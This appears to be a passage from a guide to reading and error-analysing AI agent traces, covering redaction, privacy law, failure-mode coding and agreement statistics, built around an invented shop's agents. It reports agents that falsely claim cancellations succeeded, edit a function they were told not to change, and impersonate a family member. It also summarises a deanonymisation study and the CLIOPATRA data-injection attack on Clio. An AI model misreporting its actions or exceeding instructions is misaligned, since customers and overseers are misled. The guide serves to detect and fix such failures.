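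*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) distinguishes summaries, in which a model chooses what to keep, from rule-based compaction, which keeps or drops entries by type and position. Sun and colleagues describe harnesses that first clear old tool results, then have a model summarise older parts of the conversation, and finally cut off whatever exceeds the limit.

This explains the refund session. At step 350, the harness summarised the earlier steps and left out the instruction not to change `refund_order`, so the model no longer had that instruction when it changed the function at step 412. A reader would naturally write "ignored an explicit instruction" about that step, because the full trace still has the developer's request at the top. The right note is "compaction dropped the instruction, and the agent changed the function", and the remedy is probably in the harness.

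Running memos have the same weakness. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that the harness has to compact the history before it is clear what later questions will require. A reviewer writing a memo on the first chunk doesn't yet know which detail will matter in the last one. Searching backwards avoids this because the reviewer already knows what went wrong.

Splitting work among sub-agents creates a similar gap. A sub-agent usually has its own context and returns only a summary to the main agent. The main trace then contains that summary but not the evidence behind it, and the sub-agent's trace may not show why it received its task. The team needs a shared identifier to join the traces, and the reader needs to know which parts each agent could see.

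Chen and colleagues measured how much this information helps a model find errors. A model that could navigate the record identified the right step in 30% of cases with complete traces, but in only 17% when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were removed. Compaction removes less than that, so the effect in an ordinary session is probably smaller. But Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, which record only outputs, a developer could not reliably identify the error.

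Saving the model's entire input at every step would solve the problem but would store a lot of repeated text. Without compaction, the inputs for the refund session would add up to about 162 million tokens, because each one repeats everything before it. The team can reconstruct any input if it saves the original steps once, along with the exact text that each compaction produced, what it removed, and the rule or prompt behind it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) similarly recommends keeping an original record that nobody overwrites and storing condensed versions separately, labelled with their source and version. If the harness overwrites the only copy, nobody can restore what it removed.

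### Checking summaries and counting the traces left out

Checking a summary's claims is fairly quick, since the reader only has to follow each link and see whether the entry supports the claim. Finding a failure that the summary missed requires reading the trace itself. Readers should choose traces at random, including some that the model labeled successful, and write their own notes before looking at the summary. If they read the summary first, they are likely to look for what it describes.

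If the team finds no missed failures in ten traces, up to 26% of all the summaries could still have missed one, by the same calculation as for the shop's refund sessions. Reading ten traces as long as the coding session would take 180 hours. Reading a random stretch of 100 steps from each would take 20. This tests whether the summaries report individual events correctly, but not whether they connect an early cause to a late effect, so the team should also read at least one long trace from beginning to end. When a reader's findings differ from the summary, the team should check the trace again, because people miss things in long traces too.

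Some studies avoid the problem by dropping the longest traces. Wang and colleagues excluded seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because they reasoned that no person or model reads that much in one pass. The refund session would be about seven times their limit. One of the excluded traces came from Who&When and the other six came from a second collection of just 19, which skewed what was left of that collection toward short runs. A kind of failure that never appeared in the remaining 13 could still affect up to 6 of the 19, or 32%.

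Sun and colleagues did not assign failure categories to runs that reached the five-hour time limit, because they attributed these timeouts to the environment rather than the agent's reasoning. But bad reasoning can also cause a timeout, as when an agent repeats the same mistake for five hours. Timeouts were about twice as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest (6.4% compared with 3.1%), so excluding them removes a larger share of the runs on the hardest tasks.

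The shop's team should report how many traces it left out and avoid applying its failure rates to them. It can still run quick checks on every trace. Wang and colleagues ran a text search for crashes on all 184 Who&When runs, including the one that was too long to annotate.

### The review tool

A good viewer makes all of this faster. *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025), on Husain's website hamel.dev, recommends building a viewer for the product and displaying each output in its natural form, so that an email looks like an email and code has syntax highlighting. For the refund session, the most useful display would be the final code changes, with each changed line linked to the step that produced it.

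Everything the reader needs, including the order's current status, should be on one screen, with less important details collapsed. A reader who has to open the order system in another window will eventually stop checking the status. Keyboard shortcuts for moving to the next trace, applying a label and saving a note remove small delays that add up over 100 traces. A counter such as "Trace 45 of 100" shows how much is left.

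For very long traces, the viewer should also let the reader search the full text, jump to the next error or file change, and link a note to a step. It should mark every compaction and let the reader see the context as the model had it. *DiLLS* (2026) presents a viewer for multi-agent systems that starts with summaries of what the agents did and lets developers move layer by layer down to the log of a single operation. If a model writes the summaries, they need the same checks as any other model-written summaries.

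hamel.dev also suggests displaying the verdicts of automated evaluators beside the trace. That helps with choosing what to open, but it may influence a reader who is still forming an opinion, so the viewer could hide the verdict until they have saved a note.

*AI Evals* describes a custom viewer as the most valuable investment in the whole evaluation process, and Husain often finds that teams with one iterate about ten times faster. This is an impression from consulting, and teams that build their own tools may already be more committed to reading traces. But a basic viewer takes only hours to build with a coding assistant. An off-the-shelf product may be better for a company that has to coordinate dozens of reviewers and control what each can access. In either case, hamel.dev advises keeping the interface minimal and adding a feature only when its benefit outweighs the upkeep.

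## Reading traces that contain sensitive data

A viewer that shows a whole session on one screen may show the reader names, email addresses and other details they have no right to see. A customer might mention a hospital stay to explain a late return, or give a friend's address so that a present can be sent there. `find_order` may return a phone number and years of past orders when the agent needed only one order's status. A search that is too broad can return the accounts of people who never contacted the agent. If the harness logs the model's reasoning, the trace may also contain guesses about things a customer never mentioned, such as a pregnancy.

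The shop's coding agent creates a different risk, because it reads whole files and runs commands that can print a database password. Mistral's *Data redaction* warns that prompts, tool arguments and tool results can all contain secrets as well as personal information. If a password appears in a trace, the team should change it, not just delete it from the trace, since anyone with access may already have copied it.

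*AI Evals* says that nothing replaces looking at real interactions, and lists four options in order of preference: real traces that the team has permission to read, review by experts who may already see the data, redacted or edited traces, and synthetic data as a last resort. This order favours the options that reveal most about real use, and doesn't rank them by how well they protect customers.

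### Permission to read

A client may agree to share some of its traces, or test users may let the team read theirs. The team then gets the full record, including any details that might explain a failure.

The drawback is that people who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 200 of the shop's 4,000 monthly sessions come from customers who ticked a box allowing staff to read them. A random sample of those 200 gives failure rates only for those customers, and people with an embarrassing purchase or a bitter dispute may be less likely to tick the box. The shop can partly check for this without reading anyone's messages, by using software to compare the 200 sessions with the other 3,800 on the number of steps, the share of failed tool calls and the share of sessions that involve a refund.

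Anthropic accepted a similar limitation when it let outside researchers study how people use its products. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), about 250,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, came from individual users who had opted in to have the company use their data to improve its models. The study included no business accounts, so its results may not apply to them.

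One person's permission also doesn't cover everyone in a trace. The friend who receives the present hasn't agreed to anything. A hospital can agree to share traces from an assistant it has bought, but it may not have asked its patients.

### Reviewers who already have access

When developers cannot read the traces, Husain and Shankar suggest working with experts who can, and making the product easier for those experts to check during their normal work. Their example is a medical research assistant that shows a clinician the evidence behind each claim and flags conflicting sources. When the clinician corrects a claim or resolves a conflict, the team can use that decision in its evaluations, subject to the same restrictions on storing and sharing data. Husain and Shankar warn that asking whether the final answer was helpful often gives too little information about what went wrong.

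Such corrections are useful but can't replace open coding. The clinician sees finished claims rather than tool calls, so a correction usually identifies a symptom and not the first upstream failure. A busy clinician will also approve some wrong claims, which then look like successes in the data.

It would be better to give the expert time to read some full traces and write notes. The notes can often be shared with people who aren't allowed to see the traces. For example, the note "`cancel_order` timed out, but the agent reported success" contains nothing personal, and an engineer can act on it. But a note that mentions a patient's rare disease could identify the patient, so the expert should leave out any detail that the failure doesn't depend on.

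The shop should probably try this option first. Its service manager already handles complaints and looks up orders, so reading support sessions would reveal little that the manager can't already see. The manager can also draw the random sample of 60 from all 4,000 sessions, not just those of customers who ticked the box. The order in *AI Evals* makes more sense for a supplier whose clients control the data.

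### How redaction works

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text so that more people can read a trace. It usually takes several passes. Tool calls and results have named fields, so a program can first mask every `card_number` or `phone`. Free text is harder:

1. **Patterns.** Regular expressions, which describe the shape of a piece of text, find email addresses, card numbers and common kinds of password.
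2. **Entity recognition.** A model trained to label names, places and organisations finds items that have no fixed shape.
3. **A language model.** It looks for details that identify someone only in context, or that are sensitive even if they identify nobody.

Here is what each pass might do to an invented message from one of the shop's customers:

| After this pass | Text |
|---|---|
| None | "Marta Bell, marta@example.com. I missed the return date because I was in St Anne's for a knee operation. I'm the only vet in Dunmore, so nobody could cover for me." |
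| Patterns | "Marta Bell, EMAIL. I missed the return date because I was in St Anne's for a knee operation. I'm the only vet in Dunmore, so nobody could cover for me." |
| Entity recognition | "PERSON, EMAIL. I missed the return date because I was in ORGANISATION for a knee operation. I'm the only vet in PLACE, so nobody could cover for me." |
| Language model | "PERSON, EMAIL. I missed the return date because of a HOSPITAL STAY. Nobody could cover for me at work." |

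Only the language model removes the fact that this customer is the only vet in the area. But its output is the least predictable, and if it runs on an outside provider's servers, the team has to send that provider the unredacted text. The label that replaces the removed text also matters, because if the shop gives customers more time to return goods after a hospital stay, a reader who sees only a blank cannot tell whether the agent applied that rule.

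A team can redact traces before or after storing them. Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export* recommends masking inside the application when sensitive values must never leave it, and cleaning stored traces when a team already has them and can't change the application's code. Masking the trace doesn't change what the model and tools receive.

Redacting before storage is safer because no full copy exists to steal or misuse. But if redaction removes the evidence of a failure, nobody can recover that evidence. Redacting after storage lets the team correct its rules and try again, but the team has to protect the originals in the meantime. Langfuse's *PII masking patterns for LLM applications* recommends masking specific fields and keeping traces for a short time instead of scrubbing whole texts, because scrubbing makes traces hard to debug.

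Products differ widely in what they record by default. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out messages and tool results unless a team opts in. Confident AI's *Mask Sensitive Trace Data* describes a tracer that captures everything unless a developer turns this off. Mistral's software redacts by default using regular expressions, which its documentation calls "a safety net, not a guarantee". LangChain offers settings that hide all inputs and outputs, and suggests not tracing some requests, such as those from clients who allow no retention. Clients whose sessions aren't traced never appear in a sample, so the team should state that its failure rates exclude them.

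### Blanks and pseudonyms

Blanking names in a trace can remove the evidence of a failure. Suppose a customer called Anna Bell asks the shop for a refund. The agent searches by surname, finds two customers and refunds the wrong one. With the names blanked, a reader may not be able to tell that the refund went to the wrong customer.

| Entry in the trace | Original | Blanks | Consistent pseudonyms |
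|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gives a name | Anna Bell | NAME | Clara Reed |
| Agent searches for | Bell | NAME | Reed |
| Search returns | Anna Bell, Marta Bell | NAME, NAME | Clara Reed, Judith Reed |
| Agent refunds | Marta Bell | NAME | Judith Reed |

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer because two customers share a surname. If every name in the trace is replaced with NAME, the person who asked for the refund and the person who received it look the same, so the reader would pass the session. Consistent pseudonyms, which give each real name the same substitute throughout a trace, make the mistake obvious. Numbered labels such as `PERSON_1` and `PERSON_2` would also show that the money went to the wrong person, but they would hide the shared surname that led the agent to confuse the two customers.

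Dates need similar care. Nurture Boss's assistant had trouble with requests such as "two weeks from now", and nobody could find that problem in traces with blank dates. Moving every date in a trace by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them, and using a multiple of seven also preserves the weekdays.

Replacing sensitive details inconsistently can make a trace appear to show a failure that never happened. If the software changes Leeds to York in the customer's message but misses Leeds in the tool call, the agent seems to have sent a parcel to the wrong city. Husain and Shankar advise checking that edits preserve the behaviour under evaluation. One way is for someone with access to the originals to judge 20 traces and a colleague to judge the redacted versions. Where their verdicts differ, they check whether redaction caused the difference.

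Using the same pseudonym for a customer in every session lets the team see repeated complaints, but it also builds a profile that could reveal who the customer is. Using a new pseudonym for each trace is safer, but the team then can't follow a failure across several sessions. A simple hash of an email address is a poor pseudonym because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

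### How much redaction misses

A redaction tool can be very accurate and still leave identifiers in most long traces. Suppose it catches 98% of identifiers and a trace contains 40. If misses are independent, the chance of catching all 40 is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so about 55% of such traces would still contain at least one identifier. To fully redact 95% of these traces, the tool would have to catch about 99.87% of identifiers.

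Misses are rarely independent, though. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss every occurrence of it. If the 40 identifiers are eight items that appear five times each, and the tool either catches an item everywhere or misses it everywhere, only 15% of traces leak. But if the tool catches a name four times and misses it once, that one miss may reveal whom the pseudonym stands for in the rest of the trace.

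People can be identifiable even after a tool has removed every name. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested this by telling language models, most of them with web search, to identify the interviewees in synthetic interviews about using AI at work. They based each interview on public information about a real person who had done a question-and-answer session on Reddit, so they knew the correct identity.

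Wen and Li tested redaction on 143 transcripts that at least one of 12 model configurations had already identified. The transcripts contained no personal names even before the extra redaction. The targeted redaction in the table came from a small model that they had trained on records of successful identifications.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|---|
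| No further redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
| Entity masking with Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Targeted redaction of identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details in place of true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio processed the transcripts, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and a length of time. False details were the most effective text edit, but they protected only 44 of the 143 transcripts from every configuration. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

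These percentages are much too high for a typical shop. Wen and Li chose people with public profiles, asked them about their careers, and ran the redaction tests only on transcripts whose speakers a model had already identified. Someone asking about a desk lamp reveals far less. Wen and Li found 43 matches that passed their checks (3.4%) in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Nobody has confirmed the true identities, so some matches may be wrong and others may have been missed. Wen and Li report that earlier studies found higher rates among people with distinctive work, identifying 6 of 24 interviewees who had mentioned specific research projects and 9 of 33 scientists.

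The results matter more for legal and medical products, whose users describe unusual situations at length. They also affect how a team uses a model to help read traces. Three of the models Wen and Li tested identified 15–28% of all 822 interviewees without web search, using only what the models had learned in training. An instruction to protect privacy lowered the average in the redaction tests from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its search had already retrieved it. A team should therefore turn off web search for a model that reads traces and not rely on an instruction alone.

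### Synthetic sessions

Traces from synthetic requests contain no real person's private data, but they give only limited evidence about real users. *AI Evals* lists medicine, law, specialised documents and rare languages among the areas where synthetic data is least reliable. Medicine and law are also areas where a team is most likely to need synthetic data.

Someone with access to real sessions can help improve the synthetic ones. The shop's service manager could read 30 real refund conversations and describe what makes them difficult, without copying any customer's words. A contractor could then use the descriptions to write synthetic requests that include problems the contractor would not have thought of.

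### Reading only the aggregates

Another approach is to have a model read every conversation and show people only summaries of large groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which Anthropic built for conversations with its Claude models and now calls Anthropic Insights.

Clio first has a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. It converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can explore. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

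Four measures protect users. The model is told to leave private information out of its answers about each conversation. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that writes the group summaries is also told to omit private details, and another model then removes any group whose summary still contains some. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the topics with 94% accuracy.

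The protection is not absolute. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the data recovered that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The model that checks for private information missed major leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from its published summaries and identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who add conversations. The shop would need to consider this risk too, because anyone can open a chat with its agent.

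A more basic problem for error analysts is that Clio hides individual sessions. The desk lamp session would be grouped under a label like "customers cancelling recent orders". The analyst could ask whether the agent ever reported success after a tool failed, but would first have to learn from another source that this happens. Clio also drops small groups, so a wrong-card refund that occurs four times a month would disappear. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

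The groups can also exaggerate problems. Anthropic found that a model required to name a fault in every conversation will do so even when nothing went wrong, and recommends giving it a "nothing notable" option. In its guidance to outside researchers, the company advises against using the groups to measure how common a problem is, and notes that two runs on the same data produce different groups.

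Such errors are hard to detect when nobody can check the original conversations. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on data from Claude, because people use Claude differently.

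When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, links results to accounts, and lets a few authorised employees read flagged conversations. The shop could similarly use summaries to find a busy or puzzling area, then have the service manager read sessions from it.

### What GDPR and HIPAA require

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires companies to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to collect it for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Consent is one possible legal basis, but a shop might instead rely on its legitimate interest in checking that its agent treats customers correctly, if the customers' interests don't outweigh it. The shop should tell customers that staff may read their conversations for this purpose.

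Companies must also limit the personal data they use. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Principles of Data Protection* that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. This conflicts somewhat with the order in *AI Evals*, which starts with the most informative data. Synthetic sessions can't show how the agent fails with real customers, so the shop has a good case for reading a sample of 100. The case is much weaker for letting every engineer browse all 4,000, or for testing a fix on real traces when a test account would work just as well.

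Health information has extra protection under GDPR, and a company needs a specific exemption to use it. A support agent can collect such information by accident, as in the message about the knee operation. If the team can't separate the sessions that contain it, the stricter rules apply to the whole batch.

GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but redacted traces rarely qualify. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used, including a web search. The risk of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. If one customer in a batch of 100 redacted traces is still identifiable, the shop has to treat the whole batch as personal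 data unless it handles that trace separately. Pseudonyms that someone can easily reverse don't make data anonymous. Redaction is also a use of personal data, so it needs a legal basis.

According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 30 October, so the final text may differ. For now, the shop should assume that GDPR still covers its redacted traces and avoid calling them "anonymous", because the EDPB warns against using that term when people remain identifiable.

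HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, is narrower. It covers healthcare providers, health insurers, clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data for any of them. A lamp shop isn't covered just because a customer mentions an operation. A company that runs a hospital's booking assistant is covered, and it needs a contract with the hospital that sets out how it may use the data. For many purposes, including quality checks, staff should see only the minimum data they need.

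HIPAA's Privacy Rule offers two ways to remove data from its protection. Under the "safe harbor" method, the company removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and all dates more precise than a year, and must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. Under the other method, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. A booking assistant would be difficult to study without dates, so a team that needs them may have to pay for the expert.

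### Access, outside models and deletion

Most of the shop's team does not need to see full traces. The service manager and one engineer could read the originals in a system that records who opened each trace. Everyone else could work from redacted traces, notes and counts. The EDPB lists rogue employees and the person's friends and neighbours among those who might identify someone in a dataset, so a small company in a small town should be more careful than its size might suggest.

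Sending traces to an outside model counts as sharing personal data. The EDPB gives the example of an online retailer that sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the agency works on the retailer's behalf, the records are personal data for both of them, even if the agency could not identify anyone alone. A model provider that analyses traces on the shop's instructions is in much the same position, and GDPR requires a contract between them. The team should check how long the provider keeps the text and whether it trains models on it. Using the provider that already runs the support agent may add little risk because it has received the same conversations before, while a new provider adds another place they could leak from.

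GDPR also requires the shop to delete personal data once it no longer needs it, and the Data Protection Commission expects the storage period to be kept to "a strict minimum". Copies make this difficult because they remain after the tracing software deletes the original. Somebody might export 100 traces to a spreadsheet, paste one into a chat with a colleague and save another as a test case. The team should keep a list of its exports and give each one a deletion date.

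Test cases are the hardest to delete, because a team may want to run them for years. But the shop can test for the desk lamp failure without the real customer's session. It can create a test account, order a lamp, make `cancel_order` time out and check what the agent tells the customer. If the new trace shows the same failure, the team can delete the real customer's trace.

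## Grouping notes into failure modes, counting them and knowing when to stop

In the invented example, the shop's service manager has read the batch of 100 traces and written 44 notes. One is about the desk lamp, and others read "asked for the order number, which was in the first message" and "called `find_order` nine times with the same wrong number". The manager can't yet count how often each kind of failure occurs, because no two notes use the same words. Axial coding groups the notes into a short list of defined failure modes.

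### Merging and splitting

The manager starts by putting notes that seem alike into piles, then checks whether each pile holds together.

The manager merges two of the piles into "claims a cancellation before the tool confirms it". Twelve notes describe an agent that reported a cancellation after `cancel_order` had failed, as in the desk lamp session. Three describe an agent that announced the cancellation before calling the tool. In all 15 sessions, the agent told the customer something it had no evidence for, and one rule (wait for a successful result) would cover them all.

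A pile of 19 notes labelled "repeats itself" has the opposite problem, because it combines two different failures. In nine of the notes, the agent asks customers for information they have already given. In the other ten, it keeps retrying a failed lookup with the same values. Customers see only the repeated question, and a test for one failure would not find the other, so the manager splits the pile in two.

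In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) used written rules to classify failures reported in research papers and on GitHub. They merged labels that described the same mechanism. They split failures that looked alike if the cause, the diagnostic signal or the remedy differed, and kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or engineering. After every change, they rechecked the records they had already coded. The shop's manager has to do the same after a split, or some of the earlier records will keep the old label.

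Splitting a group of notes by what a reader can see and a test could detect is safer than splitting it by cause, because nobody has investigated the causes yet. Langfuse's guide to error analysis uses the example of a phone-support chatbot for an elderly parent, which talks as if it were the parent's grown-up child. A language model had grouped sessions in which the bot failed to mention that it wasn't the child with sessions in which it actively played the child. The reviewer separated them, reasoning that they had different root causes and needed different instructions, but the guide later says that both came from the same badly tuned instruction about the bot's persona. The split is still sensible because the two behaviours look different in a trace.

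The guide also recommends naming each category after what broke, such as `missing_device_lookup` instead of `information_quality`, and aiming for 5 to 10 categories, each with a one-sentence definition.

### A full definition

One sentence is usually too little for a second person to apply consistently. The entry for the shop's most common failure mode looks like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Claims a cancellation before the tool confirms it |
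| Definition | The agent tells the customer that an order is cancelled, and the trace contains no earlier successful result from `cancel_order` for that order. |
| Counts | "Your order is cancelled and a refund is on its way", after a timeout |
| Does not count | "I've requested the cancellation but can't confirm it yet" |
| Boundary case | The agent says the order is cancelled, then calls the tool, and the call succeeds. This counts, because the agent did not know the result when it wrote the message. |

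The boundary case is the most useful line. The customer in that session got what they wanted, so a reader would leave it out if judging by the outcome but include it if judging by the agent's conduct. Either choice would be defensible, but the count is meaningless if readers choose differently.

With the definitions written, the manager goes through all 100 traces again and marks each failure mode as present or absent. Langfuse's guide includes the same second pass, which catches later failures in a trace when the original note covered only the first. In the example, the second pass confirms the original 44.

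### Counts and intervals

The counts below are numbers of traces, and the estimated shares come only from the 60 random ones.

| Failure mode | Random traces (of 60) | Targeted traces (of 40) | Estimated share of all sessions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a cancellation before the tool confirms it | 6 | 9 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Asks for information already given | 5 | 4 | 8% | 4% to 18% |
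| Omits the tracking link | 4 | 1 | 7% | 3% to 16% |
| States the wrong return window | 3 | 2 | 5% | 2% to 14% |
| Repeats a failed lookup | 0 | 10 | unknown | below about 5% |

Six of 60 is 10%, which would be 400 sessions a month. The interval shows how far the true figure could plausibly be from that. The first four rows use the Wilson interval, which for a share p in a sample of n is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

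where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.10 and n = 60, it runs from 4.7% to 20.1%, or roughly 190 to 810 sessions a month. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small counts. For a failure that never appears in the sample, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

The repeated lookup shows why the team must not pool the two groups. It appears in 10 of all 100 traces, so a pooled rate would be 10%, which would make it look as common as the false cancellations. But it appears in none of the 60 random traces, so by the rule of three its rate is below about 5%. The team has also seen ten cases among the month's 4,000 sessions, so the rate is at least 0.25%. The pooled rate is therefore between 2 and 40 times too high.

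Langfuse's guide charts failure rates for its phone-support bot from only 19 labelled traces, and rightly calls them illustrative. The most common failure, impersonating the child, has a rate of 58%, with a Wilson interval of 36% to 77%. Labelling the remaining traces would narrow the interval, but the rate still wouldn't be an estimate for live traffic because the guide deliberately over-represents slow, expensive and otherwise unusual sessions.

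### Ranking by frequency and harm

The shop's intervals overlap so much that another 60 random traces could easily reorder the middle of the list, so harm should count heavily in the ranking. The wrong return window was the least common failure mode found in the random traces, but a customer who believes it may send something back too late and lose the refund. A missing tracking link only makes a customer send another message. The manager ranks the false cancellations first, since they are both the most common and the most expensive for customers, and the wrong return window second. The repeated lookups waste time and money on model calls, but they can wait unless they leave customers without an answer.

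How often an error appears in failed sessions is a poor guide to the harm it does, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's counts of broken instructions showed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates in which several language models try to agree on an answer, comparing debates that ended with a wrong answer with 500 that ended with a correct one. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group. Models stuck to a wrong framing after a correction in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. The shop can make the same comparison because its manager marked the passing sessions too. If agents ask for the same information twice just as often in passing sessions, the habit is annoying but probably not why other sessions fail.

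### The last good stage and the first failed stage

A list of failure modes shows what goes wrong but not where in the work it starts. For agents with several stages, *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, one of the answers in *AI Evals*, recommends a transition failure matrix. Each row is the last stage that went well and each column is the stage where the first failure occurred. To fill it in, the reader records both stages for every failure. The shop's 44 notes give this:

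| Last good stage | Failed at finding the order | Failed at changing the order | Failed at telling the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| Finding the order | – | 0 | 5 |
| Getting the customer's agreement | – | 12 | 3 |

The 12 in the bottom row are sessions like the one with the desk lamp. Their failure mode is named after what the agent said, so an engineer working from the list alone might look only at the agent's messages. The matrix shows that the trouble started one stage earlier, when `cancel_order` failed. The three sessions in the next cell have the same failure mode, but in those no tool failed before the agent made its claim.

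The cell with 19 needs more care because it combines the repeated questions with the repeated lookups, which the manager had just separated, and because 14 of the 19 come from the targeted traces. In the random traces alone, that cell has 5 and the bottom row has 6. The team can use the full matrix to find examples, but it should compare cells using only the random traces.

An early error deserves priority only if it leads to something bad. *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?*, another answer in the collection, argues that fixing early stages has more impact because errors cascade. For the shop, that would mean starting with the lookups, even though the false cancellations do customers more harm.

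Li and colleagues built a different matrix, which crosses the stage of work with the capability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. Of the 1,189 GitHub failures they could place, 771 (65%) were in one cell, actions during execution. Within that cell, 61% of the failures came from outside the agent, for example from a service that had changed or gone down, and the rest came from the agent. The researchers inspected 50 cases and could see a fix in 17. Of those 17, all ten failures from outside the agent had a fix outside it, and four of the seven agent failures had a fix in the agent. A crowded cell is a good place to start, but the team still has to read the traces in it to learn what to repair.

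The matrix adds only a little for a support agent with short sessions and five failure modes. It is more useful for an agent like the shop's coding agent, whose sessions pass through many stages and can fail at any of them.

### Testing a definition with a second reader

So far everything depends on one person's reading. To test the cancellation definition, the team asks an engineer to apply it to 50 traces without seeing the manager's labels. The set contains the 15 traces the manager counted and 35 others.

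| | Engineer: present | Engineer: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Manager: present | 12 | 3 |
| Manager: absent | 5 | 30 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 traces, or 84%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. The manager marked the failure as present in 30% of the traces and the engineer in 34%. If each had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would both have said "present" in 0.30 × 0.34 = 10.2% of traces and "absent" in 0.70 × 0.66 = 46.2%, which makes 56.4% agreement by luck. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond that level, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

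(0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but the cut-offs are arbitrary. With only 50 traces, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.63 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.87.

Kappa depends on how common the failure is in the test set. Suppose the two had labelled 50 traces and both had marked the failure in 1, neither in 41, and each alone in 4. They would again agree on 84%, but kappa would be only 0.11, because two people who each say "absent" 90% of the time agree mostly by chance. This is why the team put all 15 known cases into the set. For the same reason, kappas can't be compared directly between sets in which the failure is more or less common.

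The eight disagreements are more useful than the number. In the five cases that only the engineer marked, the agent had written "I'm cancelling that for you now" and then called the tool. In the three that only the manager marked, the agent had never used the word "cancelled" but had told the customer that they wouldn't have to pay. The two readers agree to exclude messages about an action in progress and include implied claims, and they add both rules to the definition. The manager's labels already fit these rules, so the counts stay the same. Otherwise the manager would have had to relabel the batch.

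Boundary cases were also the main problem for Li and colleagues, whose pilot produced kappas of only about 0.3 to 0.4. After they rewrote their definitions and boundary rules, a second annotator who had not seen the earlier labels coded 150 of the GitHub failures and reached a kappa of 0.65 on failure type. That is a better result than the shop's 0.63, because the annotator had to choose among dozens of types while the engineer only had to say yes or no.

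Annotators tend to agree less when categories are finer. Pitre and colleagues had three annotators label 200 failed debates with as many categories as applied. They measured agreement as the number of categories annotators shared divided by the number any of them used. Agreement was 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones.

Kappa can't show that a failure mode is missing from the list, since both readers work from the same definitions. Pitre and colleagues checked for missing categories by having annotators describe in their own words what went wrong before seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% fitted one of the detailed categories. The engineer at the shop could write free notes on ten unread traces, then check whether each note matches a failure mode on the manager's list.

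### When new traces stop adding failure modes

The manager read the 100 traces in batches of 20, with the random ones first.

| Batch | How the team chose the traces | New failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | 3 |
| 2 | At random | 1 |
| 3 | At random | 0 |
| 4 | Most tool calls | 1 |
| 5 | Complaints | 0 |

Langfuse's rule of thumb is to stop when 20 traces in a row reveal no new category. Under this rule, the manager would have stopped after batch 3, before seeing any of the repeated lookups. Batch 4 revealed a new category because its traces came from a different part of the traffic.

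Glaser and Strauss anticipated this when they introduced saturation. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Saturation in qualitative research* that the original definition has the researcher look for groups that "stretch diversity of data as far as possible" before deciding that a category is complete. Many later definitions require only that nothing new turns up. Saunders and colleagues also describe saturation as a prediction about unseen data, based on data already examined. The third batch justified a prediction about more random traces but provided very little evidence about unusually long sessions.

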